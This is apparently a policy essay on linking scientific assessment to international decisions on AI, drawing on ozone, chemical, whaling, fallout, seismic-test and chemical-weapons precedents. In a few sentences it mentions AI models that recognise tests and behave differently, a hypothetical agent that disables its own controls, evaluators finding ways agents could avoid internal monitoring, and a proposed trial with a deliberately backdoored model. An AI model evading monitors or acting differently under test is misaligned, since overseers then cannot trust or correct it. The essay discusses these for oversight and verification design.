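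The main scientific difficulty was showing that UV-328 travels far enough to be a global problem. The committee accepted, among other evidence, that floating plastic and seabirds that swallow it can carry the chemical to remote places. Politics mostly affected the exemptions. Governments allowed continued use for limited periods in products such as vehicle parts, industrial coatings and blood-collection tubes, and in 2025 they reopened the listing to add an exemption for aircraft. Exemptions made the ban easier to accept but also gave industries a reason to keep lobbying after the scientific question was settled.

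Other chemicals have taken much longer. In 2006, the European Union proposed listing short-chain chlorinated paraffins, which are used in metalworking and plastics. They passed screening that year, but committee members could not agree on a risk profile until 2015, and governments did not list them until 2017. Meanwhile, manufacturers could switch to medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which are chemically similar and which governments listed only in 2025.

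The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals requires consensus to list a chemical, so a few governments can block a listing even when the treaty's expert committee finds that the chemical meets the criteria. The committee reached that conclusion about chrysotile asbestos in 2005, but a few governments have blocked the listing since 2006, most recently in 2025. Listing would require exporters to respect importing countries' informed decisions about whether to accept asbestos, but would not ban it. The voting rule may not fully explain the outcome, because asbestos has unusually determined defenders, but so few countries could not have stopped the listing under the Stockholm Convention, which allows a majority vote.

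### The whaling procedure that governments did not use

The 1946 whaling convention requires changes to its catch rules to be "based on scientific findings". The International Whaling Commission, made up of member governments, can change the rules by a three-quarters majority, but a government that objects in time is not bound by the change.

In 1982 the commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, to begin in the 1985–86 season. Its Scientific Committee had not recommended stopping the hunting of every stock. Governments promised to review the ban using the best scientific advice and to consider new catch limits by 1990.

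The committee therefore set out to design a safer way of calculating catch limits. An earlier method had required facts about whale populations that nobody could reliably establish. Scientists developed five competing procedures and tested them in computer simulations of a century of whaling, in which survey estimates were wrong, past catches were under-reported or the environment deteriorated. They selected the Revised Management Procedure, which needs only past catches and regular estimates of whale numbers. It allows no catch from a stock it estimates to be below 54 per cent of its original size. If whalers do not provide new surveys, it gradually reduces their limit to zero.

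The commission refused to adopt the procedure in 1993, although the Scientific Committee had recommended it unanimously. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. A year later, governments accepted the procedure in principle but said they would not use it until they had also agreed on inspection and observation rules. They never agreed on those rules, and talks reached an impasse in 2006. The commission has not used the procedure to set any commercial quotas.

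The inspection dispute had a real basis, since the Soviet Union had killed tens of thousands of whales without reporting them. But many governments opposed commercial whaling whatever the scientists said about its effect on whale numbers. Others wanted to resume it, and neither side had three-quarters of the votes. Japan's 2018 proposal to allow a return to commercial whaling received 27 votes in favor and 41 against.

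Norway, which had objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and uses its own version of the procedure to set quotas. Japan left the commission in 2019 and says it also bases its catch limits on the procedure. The scientists had produced a usable method, but without an agreement each country could decide how cautiously to apply it. The deadlock was not necessarily bad for whales, because the moratorium stayed in place and several populations recovered.

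### When decision links have worked

*Just Say No to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Targets*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, warns that the ozone treaty is a model only for problems that share its crucial features. Comparing the ozone treaty with the other two helps identify those features.

| Condition | Ozone: the original CFCs | Stockholm Convention | Commercial whaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of regulated items | Five CFCs | Twelve chemicals at first, over thirty now | About a dozen large whale species |
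| Measurable harm | Ozone loss and chlorine levels | Levels in wildlife and people | Whale numbers, with wide margins of error |
| Available substitutes | For most uses within a decade | Varies; exemptions where there are none | Other oils and meats |
| Few producers | Five dominant firms | Varies by chemical | A handful of countries |
| No veto for a single state | Two-thirds, with a double majority | Three-quarters, with an opt-out | Three-quarters, with an opt-out |
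| Shared aim | Yes | Yes | No |

Whaling met most of these conditions about as well as the chemicals did. Unlike with the chemicals, governments disagreed about the purpose of the rules, and no finding about whale stocks could settle whether people should hunt whales at all. Three treaties are too few to show that every condition is necessary, but the table gives reasonable questions to ask about AI.

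### How AI compares

A tonne of CFC-12 has the same effect on ozone wherever and whenever it is made, but an AI model can change after it is tested, because its developer can retrain it or connect it to new tools. A treaty that listed models by name would soon be out of date, and developers could replace a listed model with a slightly different one, much as manufacturers could switch from short-chain to medium-chain paraffins. Governments could instead write criteria, as they did for the Stockholm Convention's screening stage, and apply them to any model with a given dangerous ability. But some models can recognize a test and behave differently, a problem that does not arise when measuring how quickly a chemical breaks down.

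Some harm from AI is measurable, such as cyberattacks in which criminals used it, but the risk of losing control of a system is not yet. Ho and colleagues expected the limited research on advanced AI to be a significant problem for any international assessment body. The ozone treaty is somewhat encouraging, because governments signed it before anyone had confirmed a global loss of ozone. However, they could predict how chlorine would build up and had instruments that could soon show whether the theory of ozone depletion was right.

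The availability of substitutes is probably the hardest condition for AI to meet. Refrigerator buyers did not care which gas cooled their food, but buyers of the most advanced AI want its capabilities, and those same capabilities can make it dangerous. A smaller or more specialized model may be good enough for translation or customer service, but not for a government that wants to outdo a rival's military research.

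Safeguards are easier to replace. If assessors found that a common method of blocking requests for help with biological weapons had failed, developers could adopt another without giving up the whole product. A group modelled on the ozone treaty's technology panel could have engineers from competing companies compare the cost and reliability of these methods. Parson found that such groups failed when members expected the result to bring particular companies large gains or losses. Protecting models from theft might therefore be a better subject for the group than deciding which company's model is safe enough to release.

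AI most resembles the ozone case in having few producers. The five leading CFC manufacturers were based in four countries, and a similarly small group of companies, mostly in the United States and China, develops the most advanced AI. But the number of companies able to reach any given level of capability may not stay small. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for $1 million in four years. Inspectors could monitor a few companies at first, but a slow procedure might not produce a rule until hundreds of others could build an equally capable model.

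No AI agreement yet has a voting rule for binding limits. One could adapt the ozone treaty's double majority by requiring separate majorities among the countries that develop the most advanced AI and among all the others. If the first group contained only the United States and China, each would have a veto, since a majority would require both. If it contained five countries, any three would be enough for a majority in that group.

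Even then, the major AI powers might insist on an opt-out like those in the Stockholm and whaling treaties. The United States, which never ratified the Stockholm Convention, would be especially likely to want one. An opt-out does limited damage in a pollution treaty, because the remaining parties' cuts still help, but it could make an AI agreement ineffective if one developer outside the rules could cause a catastrophe.

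Governments do not yet share a general aim for AI. Some want to slow the development of the most capable systems, while others want to build them first. They are more likely to agree on a narrow purpose, such as keeping AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons. A rule linking scientific findings to decisions for that purpose could survive disagreements about other AI policy, as long as the agreement stated the purpose clearly enough for experts to test whether a safeguard met it.

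## Scientific advice when the evidence is secret

Much of the evidence on the most advanced AI is not public, whereas anyone who doubts an IPCC finding can read the papers behind it. Companies hold incident records, details of their safeguards and test results for unreleased models. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have their own evidence, which they rarely discuss. An assessor who reads only published work may therefore learn of a danger months after a developer's staff do.

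Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A full account of how a safeguard failed could help someone defeat it, and rivals could copy a training method if it were described publicly. Companies may also want to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, and outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies.

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear and chemical weapons, and three expert groups found different ways to give advice without seeing all the secrets.

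### Measuring the fallout from secret bombs

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) first met in March 1956, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The three countries kept their bomb designs secret, but the fallout landed on other countries, where scientists could measure it in rain, soil and milk. Governments sent such measurements to the committee, which evaluated them together. If a nuclear power had understated the fallout, other countries' data could have contradicted it.

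Governments also chose the experts. The General Assembly picked fifteen states, and each appointed its own scientists. According to the record of the UN General Assembly's debate, India proposed including Egypt and Mexico, and a delegate warned against creating "an oligarchy in the field of atomic energy". Both countries got seats. In 2010, delegations were still asking for a larger membership while warning against politicizing the work, according to the United Nations' *Amid 'Renaissance of Nuclear Energy', Users Eager to Evaluate Risk* (2010). The committee now has 31 member states.

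The committee's work was always partly political. Radioactive debris can reveal how a bomb was built, so intelligence agencies wanted the same samples as the health researchers. Some historians argue that governments supported the committee partly to put off demands for a test ban. The Soviet Union wanted the 1958 report to call for an end to testing, but most members refused. The report said only that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health.

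In 1963 the three powers agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The UN Information Service (2006) credits the committee's reports of 1958 and 1962 with laying the scientific grounds for this treaty, but this is the UN's view of its own committee. Public protest and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also pushed governments towards a deal. The treaty gave the committee no formal role.

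UNSCEAR leaves safety standards to bodies such as the IAEA, so the figures a state supplied did not automatically become limits on what it could do. This probably made it easier for rival states to submit data.

AI's nearest equivalent to fallout is harm that people outside the companies can observe. Banks and hospitals can count AI-assisted attacks on their systems without a developer's permission, and an assessor could compare the counts across countries. But the assessor could learn little from them about a dangerous model that its developer had not yet released.

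### Seismologists prepare for a test ban

The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, largely because governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. Instruments can record an underground explosion from far away, but a small one may look like an earthquake.

Experts from East and West had already discussed this problem in Geneva in 1958. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by a participant in the later work, describes a British proposal for up to 170 monitoring posts. The network, which governments never built, would have identified 90 per cent of earthquakes at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest, which the Soviet Union estimated at 20 a year and the United States at 100.

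Some of the evidence came from agencies with an interest in the result. The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for making the country's bombs. After the first fully contained underground explosion, in Nevada in 1957, it announced that instruments had detected the blast no farther than 400 kilometres away. Scientists protested, and the estimate rose to 3,700 kilometres. That figure was also doubtful, because the Alaskan recording it was based on contained many similar signals from the same day.

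In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva created an ad hoc Group of Scientific Experts, which met until 1996 under a series of mandates. It was asked to specify a network of seismic stations, the links for sending their data and the centres that would analyse the data. Any member of the conference could send experts, and other states could ask to join. Scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and both German states took part in the early sessions. According to North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, the group adopted all its reports and procedures unanimously.

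At first, states would routinely share only brief measurements, such as a signal's arrival time and strength. They would send full recordings, which other scientists could analyze themselves, only on request. Some governments objected for years to sharing continuous recordings, until political changes at the end of the Cold War removed their objections. The experts tested the system mainly on natural earthquakes, so states could take part without revealing anything about their weapons.

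The group ran three large trials.

| Start of trial | What states exchanged | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| October 1984 | Brief measurements, sent over the weather services' telecommunications network | Most procedures worked, but some needed further development |
| April 1991 | Measurements and full recordings from 60 stations in 34 countries | Daily operation was possible, but four data centres often disagreed |
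| January 1995 | Recordings from 133 stations in 49 countries by August 1996 | A single data centre could do the work |

The 1991 trial, which collected data for 42 days, exposed the most problems. Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed the data, but all four reported only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). About a fifth of the signal readings arrived late. Roughly half of the stations were in or near Europe, while Africa and South America had few. The group had not yet studied how to tell explosions from earthquakes, which a test ban would depend on.

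The experts found it so hard to reconcile the four centres' results that they decided to use a single centre. It opened in Arlington, Virginia, and visiting scientists from more than 30 countries worked there. In a 1996 experiment, two teams independently analysed the same data and differed mainly over events near the system's detection limit.

### What the test ban did with the design

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994. By the end of the conference's 1995 session, the draft was 97 pages long and contained more than 1,200 disputed passages, according to the Acronym Institute. But the negotiators had largely agreed on the monitoring system, including where to put the stations.

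The draft treaty adopted the concepts from the third trial, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-cinquième session* (1996). The trial network already included 32 of the treaty's 50 planned primary seismic stations and 38 of its 120 auxiliary ones. The treaty organization's own data centre in Vienna took over in February 2000.

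The centre publishes the location, strength and other characteristics of an event, but leaves governments to decide whether it was a nuclear explosion. Governments can also use information from their own monitoring to request an inspection, as *Seismology and CTBT Verification* explains. They can therefore keep some of their methods secret, but the shared data make it harder for them to mislead others about what happened.

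The experts could not create the political will for a ban. The Conference on Disarmament (1986) reported that some delegations considered the group's work "organically linked" to progress on a treaty, while others thought such questions lay outside its technical responsibilities. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) describes the research agenda as unconnected to political negotiations. This separation probably helped the group survive the years when talks made no progress. The treaty has not entered into force because it still needs ratification by the United States, China and several other countries.

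### A scientific board under the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Its organization in The Hague inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) considers these inspection powers vital to the treaty.

The convention also provides for a Scientific Advisory Board, which answers to the organization's director-general. Governments nominate candidates, and the director-general appoints 25 of them as independent experts. The board relies mainly on published research and briefings, while inspectors handle the confidential information about factories and stockpiles. The director-general sends the board's reports to the member states with a response. The states do not have to approve them, but the director-general has considerable influence over which questions the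 board studies.

One of these questions concerned drugs that act on the brain. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia said the gas was based on fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, but did not disclose its exact composition. Outsiders learned more from traces of the gas, as they had from fallout. In 2012, scientists at Britain's defence laboratory reported finding two drugs related to fentanyl in survivors' clothing and urine.

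The advisory board warned that police could not safely use such drugs as an aerosol, because they could not control how much each person inhaled. In December 2021 the treaty's member states voted to treat this use as inconsistent with the convention, over the opposition of Russia and others. The advice supported the decision but did not trigger it, and states took nearly two decades after the siege to act.

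Some governments want a similar board for the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. In August 2025 the chair of a working group presented a plan based on the chemical weapons board, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). Delegates discussed what "consensus" would mean in the experts' reports. According to another of the project's accounts, it remained unclear how the advice would fit with governments' own assessments and whether it should cover compliance. An AI board would face the same questions, since governments with intelligence agencies often believe they know more than a public report can include.

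### The exclusion of military AI

UNSCEAR, the seismologists and the chemical weapons board all dealt with weapons or their effects, but the UN AI Panel is not allowed to assess military AI. This limit probably made it easier for governments to adopt the panel's founding resolution without a vote, but it excludes some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

Suppose researchers show that an AI agent sometimes disables the controls meant to stop it. The panel can report the risk this poses at a power company that uses the agent. If an air force uses the same agent to plan missions, the danger may be greater, but the panel cannot assess that use or ask the air force how it tests the controls.

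The panel could reasonably interpret the exclusion as covering military uses but not the abilities of models that civilians also use. It could then assess whether a commercial model can help design a weapon or break into a computer network, regardless of who its customers are. A government that dislikes a finding might still object that the panel has exceeded its mandate. It could also transfer a civilian project to its defence ministry so that the panel could not assess it. To prevent this, states could write an AI safety agreement that covers any system above a given level of capability, whoever runs it, but most armed forces would resist.

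States discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. At a Geneva meeting that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting to negotiate rules. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the result was weaker because of opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

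These talks do not fill the gap in the panel's mandate, because governments send their own experts and no independent body assesses the evidence. The talks also concern weapons that attack targets, so they leave out much of what armed forces do with general-purpose AI, such as hacking and intelligence analysis.

### Government institutes and trusted intermediaries

National AI institutes can see some of what companies do not publish. In late 2024, the British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, under voluntary arrangements, and published some of the results. A government institute can also compare a company's data with classified intelligence. But Chinese and American officials would have little reason to trust each other's findings if they could not check the evidence.

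Sharing safety information is risky because a test that reveals a weakness may also reveal how a system works. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI. One of them, by Jeffrey Ding, finds that countries needed a lot of trust to cooperate on complex nuclear safety technology because each risked exposing sensitive information. Commercial secrets can also be an obstacle. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method for verifying the biological weapons treaty because of concerns about proprietary information. They expect countries to accept more openness about AI if those countries think the risks are greater.

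An intermediary could collect confidential data and publish only the combined results. Suppose five developers privately report 3, 0, 7, 2 and 4 serious incidents in a year. The intermediary could announce a total of 16 without saying which company had the most. This protects confidentiality less well when there are few developers. If only two took part, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. A total also hides how severe the incidents were, and 16 minor failures are less worrying than one case in which a company lost control of a model. The intermediary would therefore need permission to describe serious cases in general terms. It would also need staff who could check that the companies were reporting honestly.

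### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026, two leading developers began giving outside evaluators much deeper access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of the nonprofit METR would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

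OpenAI described its arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. A delay could matter if governments were about to meet, since they may not consider a finding published a week after one review until the next review a year later.

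That October, METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An assessor with only the published report would probably have been too confident in the monitoring.

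Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid it. They also found that when the tests began, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

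These published reports count as existing research, so the UN AI Panel could use them without seeing any secrets. It would help if evaluators always stated whether the redactions removed anything that would change a reader's conclusion. In its comment on the missing examples, METR told readers that the full evidence was less reassuring, without disclosing the details.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, whereas these evaluators depend on agreements with the companies. They may hesitate to publish harsh criticism for fear of losing access, although METR's reports suggest that this has not stopped them from criticizing the companies. Both companies are American, so the arrangements provide no information about Chinese developers or military projects. States could require such access in an AI safety agreement,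 with an independent reviewer to settle disputes over redactions.

### Preparing verification before there is an agreement

Governments would be more willing to limit AI if they could check whether others were complying. VERTIC, a British organization that studies how to verify treaties, concludes from the seismologists' work that experts can prepare verification even when governments have not committed to negotiating. In 2017 it consulted researchers, diplomats and officials in Vienna and Pretoria about creating a similar group for nuclear disarmament. It acknowledged that the group's work would be harder than monitoring explosions because it would involve highly sensitive materials and facilities.

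In this respect, monitoring AI is more like verifying nuclear disarmament than detecting nuclear tests. Shock waves from an explosion cross borders, but a training run takes place inside a data centre. Outsiders may notice a new building, its electricity use or large purchases of chips, but none of these shows what the resulting model can do. Developers can also copy a finished model to another country.

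Scientists could still start with harmless substitutes, as the seismologists did with earthquakes. In one trial, the organizers could secretly train an openly available model to misbehave in certain situations, then ask institutes in several countries to test it. If one institute found the hidden behaviour and three missed it, governments would know that the test was not ready for use in a treaty. In another trial, inspectors could try to confirm, without seeing the developer's code or data, how much computing power a training run had used. The organizers would know the true figure, so they could measure the inspectors' error.

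Such a group would have to work much faster than the seismologists, who agreed in 1987 to hold their second trial and ran its main phase in 1991. AI trials would not require a worldwide network of instruments, so a first round might take months. But the group would need to repeat the trials often, because newer models may detect a test that older ones did not.

The UN AI Panel cannot run these trials, since its mandate covers only existing research. Participants in VERTIC's workshops thought a disarmament group should get its mandate from the General Assembly, so that all countries would have a stake in it. An AI group with that kind of mandate would probably provoke the same American objections as the panel did. A smaller group that included both American and Chinese scientists might be more useful at first, because any limit on the most advanced systems would work only if both countries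 trusted the results. Other states could join later, as China did with the seismologists' group.

Governments might also use technical preparation as an excuse to avoid negotiating. The seismologists worked for 18 years before the treaty talks began, though the Cold War explains the delay better than their research does. AI experts could reduce this risk by publishing each trial's error rates and stating which kinds of limits they can already verify. A government that claimed verification was impossible would then have to explain what was wrong with the results.

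## Possible links for AI, tested on one case

### Which agreement to serve

Governments could link an assessment of AI to one treaty open to every state, to an agreement among a smaller group, or to several agreements at once. They could also leave it unlinked until a more suitable agreement exists.

The case for waiting is that existing agreements contain few rules that a scientific finding could change. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the Council of Europe's convention, the only binding treaty on AI, covers AI systems in general, not the capabilities of general-purpose models. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions negotiated or signed it, but doing so gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose AI. But if governments wait until there is an alarming finding, they will have to negotiate the link when everyone already knows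 which countries the finding hurts.

A universal treaty would carry the most political weight and save small countries the cost of attending many meetings. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international bodies to show what can go wrong with separate treaties on connected problems. The ozone treaty encouraged companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments corrected this only decades later, with the Kigali Amendment.

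The main drawback of a universal treaty is how long it takes. Governments needed three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol and another eight to bring it into force. Cihon and colleagues also compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a cut of 38 per cent. The later round covered much more than tariffs, so the number of countries explains only part of the difference.

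Broad membership can also weaken the rules. Negotiators kept most legal obligations out of the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The other parties accepted this weaker text, but the United States has since left the agreement twice.

A smaller group, such as the few countries that develop the most advanced models, could move faster and accept stricter rules. Ho and colleagues warn that such groups may find it harder to enlist other countries later. A shared assessment could reduce this problem, because outsiders would at least have seen the evidence behind the rules. The group could use the UN AI Panel's published reports without the General Assembly's permission, but it would need the panel's consent to get answers to its own questions.

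The biodiversity panel, IPBES, serves several treaties. Both governments and environmental agreements can send it requests under its *Procedure for receiving and prioritizing requests put to the Platform* (2013). According to IPBES's *Engagement related to multilateral environmental agreements*, its secretariat has signed memoranda of cooperation with five conventions, which cover biological diversity, migratory species, wetlands, trade in endangered species, and desertification. The parties to the endangered species treaty, CITES, wanted a "two-way relationship" in which they would contribute to the panel's work as well as use it.

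The IPBES plenary decides which requests to accept. The same request sometimes comes from more than one source, as when Bolivia and the conference of the parties to the biodiversity convention both asked for an assessment of "living well in balance and harmony with Mother Earth". No single treaty can direct IPBES, and if one treaty collapsed, IPBES could still serve the others.

The drawback is that requests have to wait. IPBES calls for them only towards the end of each work programme, and the first programme ran from 2014 to 2018. An AI panel that collected questions every five years would answer many of them after they had stopped mattering. It could accept questions all year and reserve part of its time for urgent ones, but it would then need a published rule for choosing among them. Without one, the governments that pay for its work might expect their questions to be answered first.

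### What happened when the United States left

A formal tie might expose the science and the treaty to the same political attack. A test came on 7 January 2026, when President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the UNFCCC, the IPCC and IPBES. In a fact sheet, the White House accused many of the 66 of promoting "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs", according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026).

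Under Article 25 of the UNFCCC, a party's withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN Secretary-General receives its written notice. The United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) dates the American notice to 27 February 2026, so the United States remains a party until 27 February 2027.

The IPCC has no exit procedure. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part, and a government that wants to leave stops attending, nominating authors and paying. According to Carbon Brief, the United States had been doing this since early 2025. It missed the sessions in Hangzhou and Lima, its first absences since 1988, and NASA ended the contract for the staff who supported the working group on cutting emissions.

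The scientific work has continued with less money. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from American institutions in the seventh assessment, although their government had nominated none of them. Universities and charities have been raising money for their travel. The United States had provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, roughly $67 million. Ekonomim's *İklim krizinin bilimsel hafızasını tutan IPCC, finansman kriziyle karşı karşıya* reported that in the spring of 2026 the panel was considering online meetings and cuts to translation, and that its chair warned the assessment would be at risk unless other governments paid more. The dispute over the assessment's timetable, however, is between governments that have stayed in the IPCC.

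The treaty also lost American contributions, which typically made up about 22 per cent of its secretariat's core budget. Michael Bloomberg and other donors promised to cover the gap. The United States will no longer have to report its emissions, which it had already failed to do in 2025. Independent researchers can still estimate its carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from energy statistics, though other gases are harder to estimate. Such an exit would do more damage to an AI agreement, because outsiders have no comparable way to estimate the results of a company's tests on an unreleased model.

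The rest of the record gives little support to the idea that the link between the two bodies caused the joint exit. The United States also left IPBES, although it had never joined the biodiversity convention that IPBES mainly serves. In Trump's first term it left the Paris Agreement and cut its payments to the IPCC, but it stayed in the IPCC and the UNFCCC. The 2026 list also omits the ozone treaty, whose rules depend more closely on scientific assessments than those of any climate treaty. The administration seems to have chosen bodies mainly by subject and political outlook. The link may still have contributed, since a government that rejects climate policy has more reason to object to the IPCC if treaties use its findings.

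Separate membership does make it easier for a country to return. Lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the UNFCCC without a new Senate vote, and the treaty would bind the United States again only 90 days after the country filed the papers. The United States could return to the IPCC just by sending a delegation to the next session. An AI agreement that made its assessor an internal organ, open only to parties, would lose this advantage.

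No state can leave the UN AI Panel, because its members are individuals. A hostile government could still withhold money and data, or press others to stay away. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened negotiators with tariffs and visa restrictions if they backed a plan to cut emissions from shipping, and governments later delayed the plan. An AI safety agreement could at least require a state that withdraws to keep supplying safety data until its notice period ends.

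### Four published proposals

In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI. Because so little research existed for it to assess, they suggested that it also organize conferences, publish research agendas and write a shared conceptual framework, as IPBES had done. They wanted a clear buffer between the experts and policymakers, but added that the Commission could copy the IPCC's line-by-line approval if legitimacy was the main concern.

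The proposal does not tie the Commission to a treaty, and it leaves standards to a separate organization. Ho and colleagues doubted that a Commission with broad political representation could build consensus effectively, and thought that less formal advisory panels might keep up better with the pace of AI.

The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 would give experts much more power. It would cover civilian and military models, and its parties would have to include the United States and China. National AI safety institutes would set a limit on training computation, above which a developer would have to accept audits of its models, security and management. Cloud companies would report how much computation their customers used, so deciding whether a developer had crossed the limit would mostly involve counting the computation it used.

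If a project crossed the limit, the institutes would examine the model and decide whether it posed an "unacceptable risk". If they decided it did, states would have to ensure that its development paused. The paper's abstract describes the institutes as having the authority to pause development, but the detailed provisions leave enforcement to the states.

This is a decision link in which the same people estimate the risk and decide how much risk is too much. It also relies on each country's institute to examine its own companies' models, since an institute may not get deep access to models developed abroad. Other countries would have to accept its results. Beijing would be suspicious if an American institute cleared an American model, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce such suspicion, but they do not suggest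 that it also make the judgement about risk.

The main proposal from 2026 reverses the experts' role. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO's members and China have already capped the computation used to train a model, and asks how they should decide when to raise the cap. Finke surveyed earlier agreements, including nuclear, naval and environmental treaties, and found that none set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover withdrawal by a single state.

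Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a company has built a large data centre so far.

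Experts would therefore help lift a restriction that states had imposed, whereas in the conditional treaty their judgement starts one. Finke's design leaves the final decision with governments, but it favours any party that wants the limits to end, because extending them requires agreement. Finke mentions that letting a chosen subset of the parties approve the conditions could resolve a deadlock over them.

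Chinese and British researchers led the work on *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. The paper calls for a system centred on the United Nations and describes the IPCC's combination of repeated assessment and policy advice as a blueprint for assessing AI risks. The UN AI Panel would be the natural assessor in such a system and in the framework Guterres called for in Bridgetown. The panel already exists, but the government with the most computing power rejects it, which is the opposite of the problem with Finke's plan.

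### An invented finding

In this invented case, states have agreed on a danger level for AI models that can attack electricity networks. A class of models crosses it when a model shuts down a realistic copy of a regional grid, without human help, in at least one of every ten attempts. Three institutes test the newest models 100 times each and record 14, 12 and 6 successes. The assessors report with medium confidence that the class has crossed the level. Their report comes out two months after the states' yearly meeting.

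In IPCC reports, "medium confidence" describes how strong the evidence is and how well the sources agree, not how probable a finding is. States that want to weigh costs against risks also need a probability, so suppose the assessors add that there is a 60 per cent chance that the class has really crossed the level.

The table shows how three designs would handle the report. The second takes its timetable and voting rule from the ozone treaty and requires separate majorities among the countries that develop the most advanced AI and among the others. In the third, the finding itself triggers a restriction under which developers may offer the models only to vetted customers and may not publish them for download.

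| | Reporting only | Yearly review with technical annexes | Decision link with a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Each government or company that chooses to | States, by amending the annex on safeguards | National regulators, once the assessors report |
| Who can block | Nobody can block the report; anyone can ignore it | A majority of either group of countries, or just over a third of all parties | Two-thirds of the parties, by voting to end the restriction |
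| Time until a binding rule | None set | 16 months | 14 days |
| If the finding is wrong | The assessors publish a correction | The rule lasts at least 12 months | The restriction ends after 90 days unless states renew it |

#### Reporting only

The assessors could publish their finding within weeks, and a careful developer might restrict its models the next day. A government with suitable domestic powers could order its companies to do the same. But a developer that restricted its models alone could lose customers to one that did not. States would not discuss the finding together for another ten months, and they would have no duty to decide anything when they did.

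A false alarm would do limited damage under this design. Some companies would delay a product unnecessarily, and governments might take the next warning less seriously. But if the finding were right, the public's protection would depend on the least careful developer.

#### A yearly review

The ozone treaty's timetable requires proposals six months before a meeting, so a state in the invented case would have four months after the report to draft one. The meeting would adopt the proposal in month ten, and the new rule would bind everyone in month 16, after the usual six months' notice. If the report had appeared five months before a meeting, a proposal based on it would have missed the deadline. The rule would have had to wait for the following meeting and would have taken effect in month 23.

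AI developers could release several generations of models in that time. States could shorten both periods to one month, which would bring the rule into force in month 11. They could also call an emergency meeting and finish in about two months. A shorter procedure gives small delegations less time to consult experts at home, so they might accept it only for a short list of urgent subjects.

The review also lets governments fit the rule to the problem, an advantage that the timetable does not show. For example, they might exempt electricity companies that use the models to find weaknesses in their own networks. They might also reject the proposal for good reasons, such as the third institute's result. If five countries were in the developers' group, three of them could stop the amendment, whereas a single country could stop it under a consensus rule.

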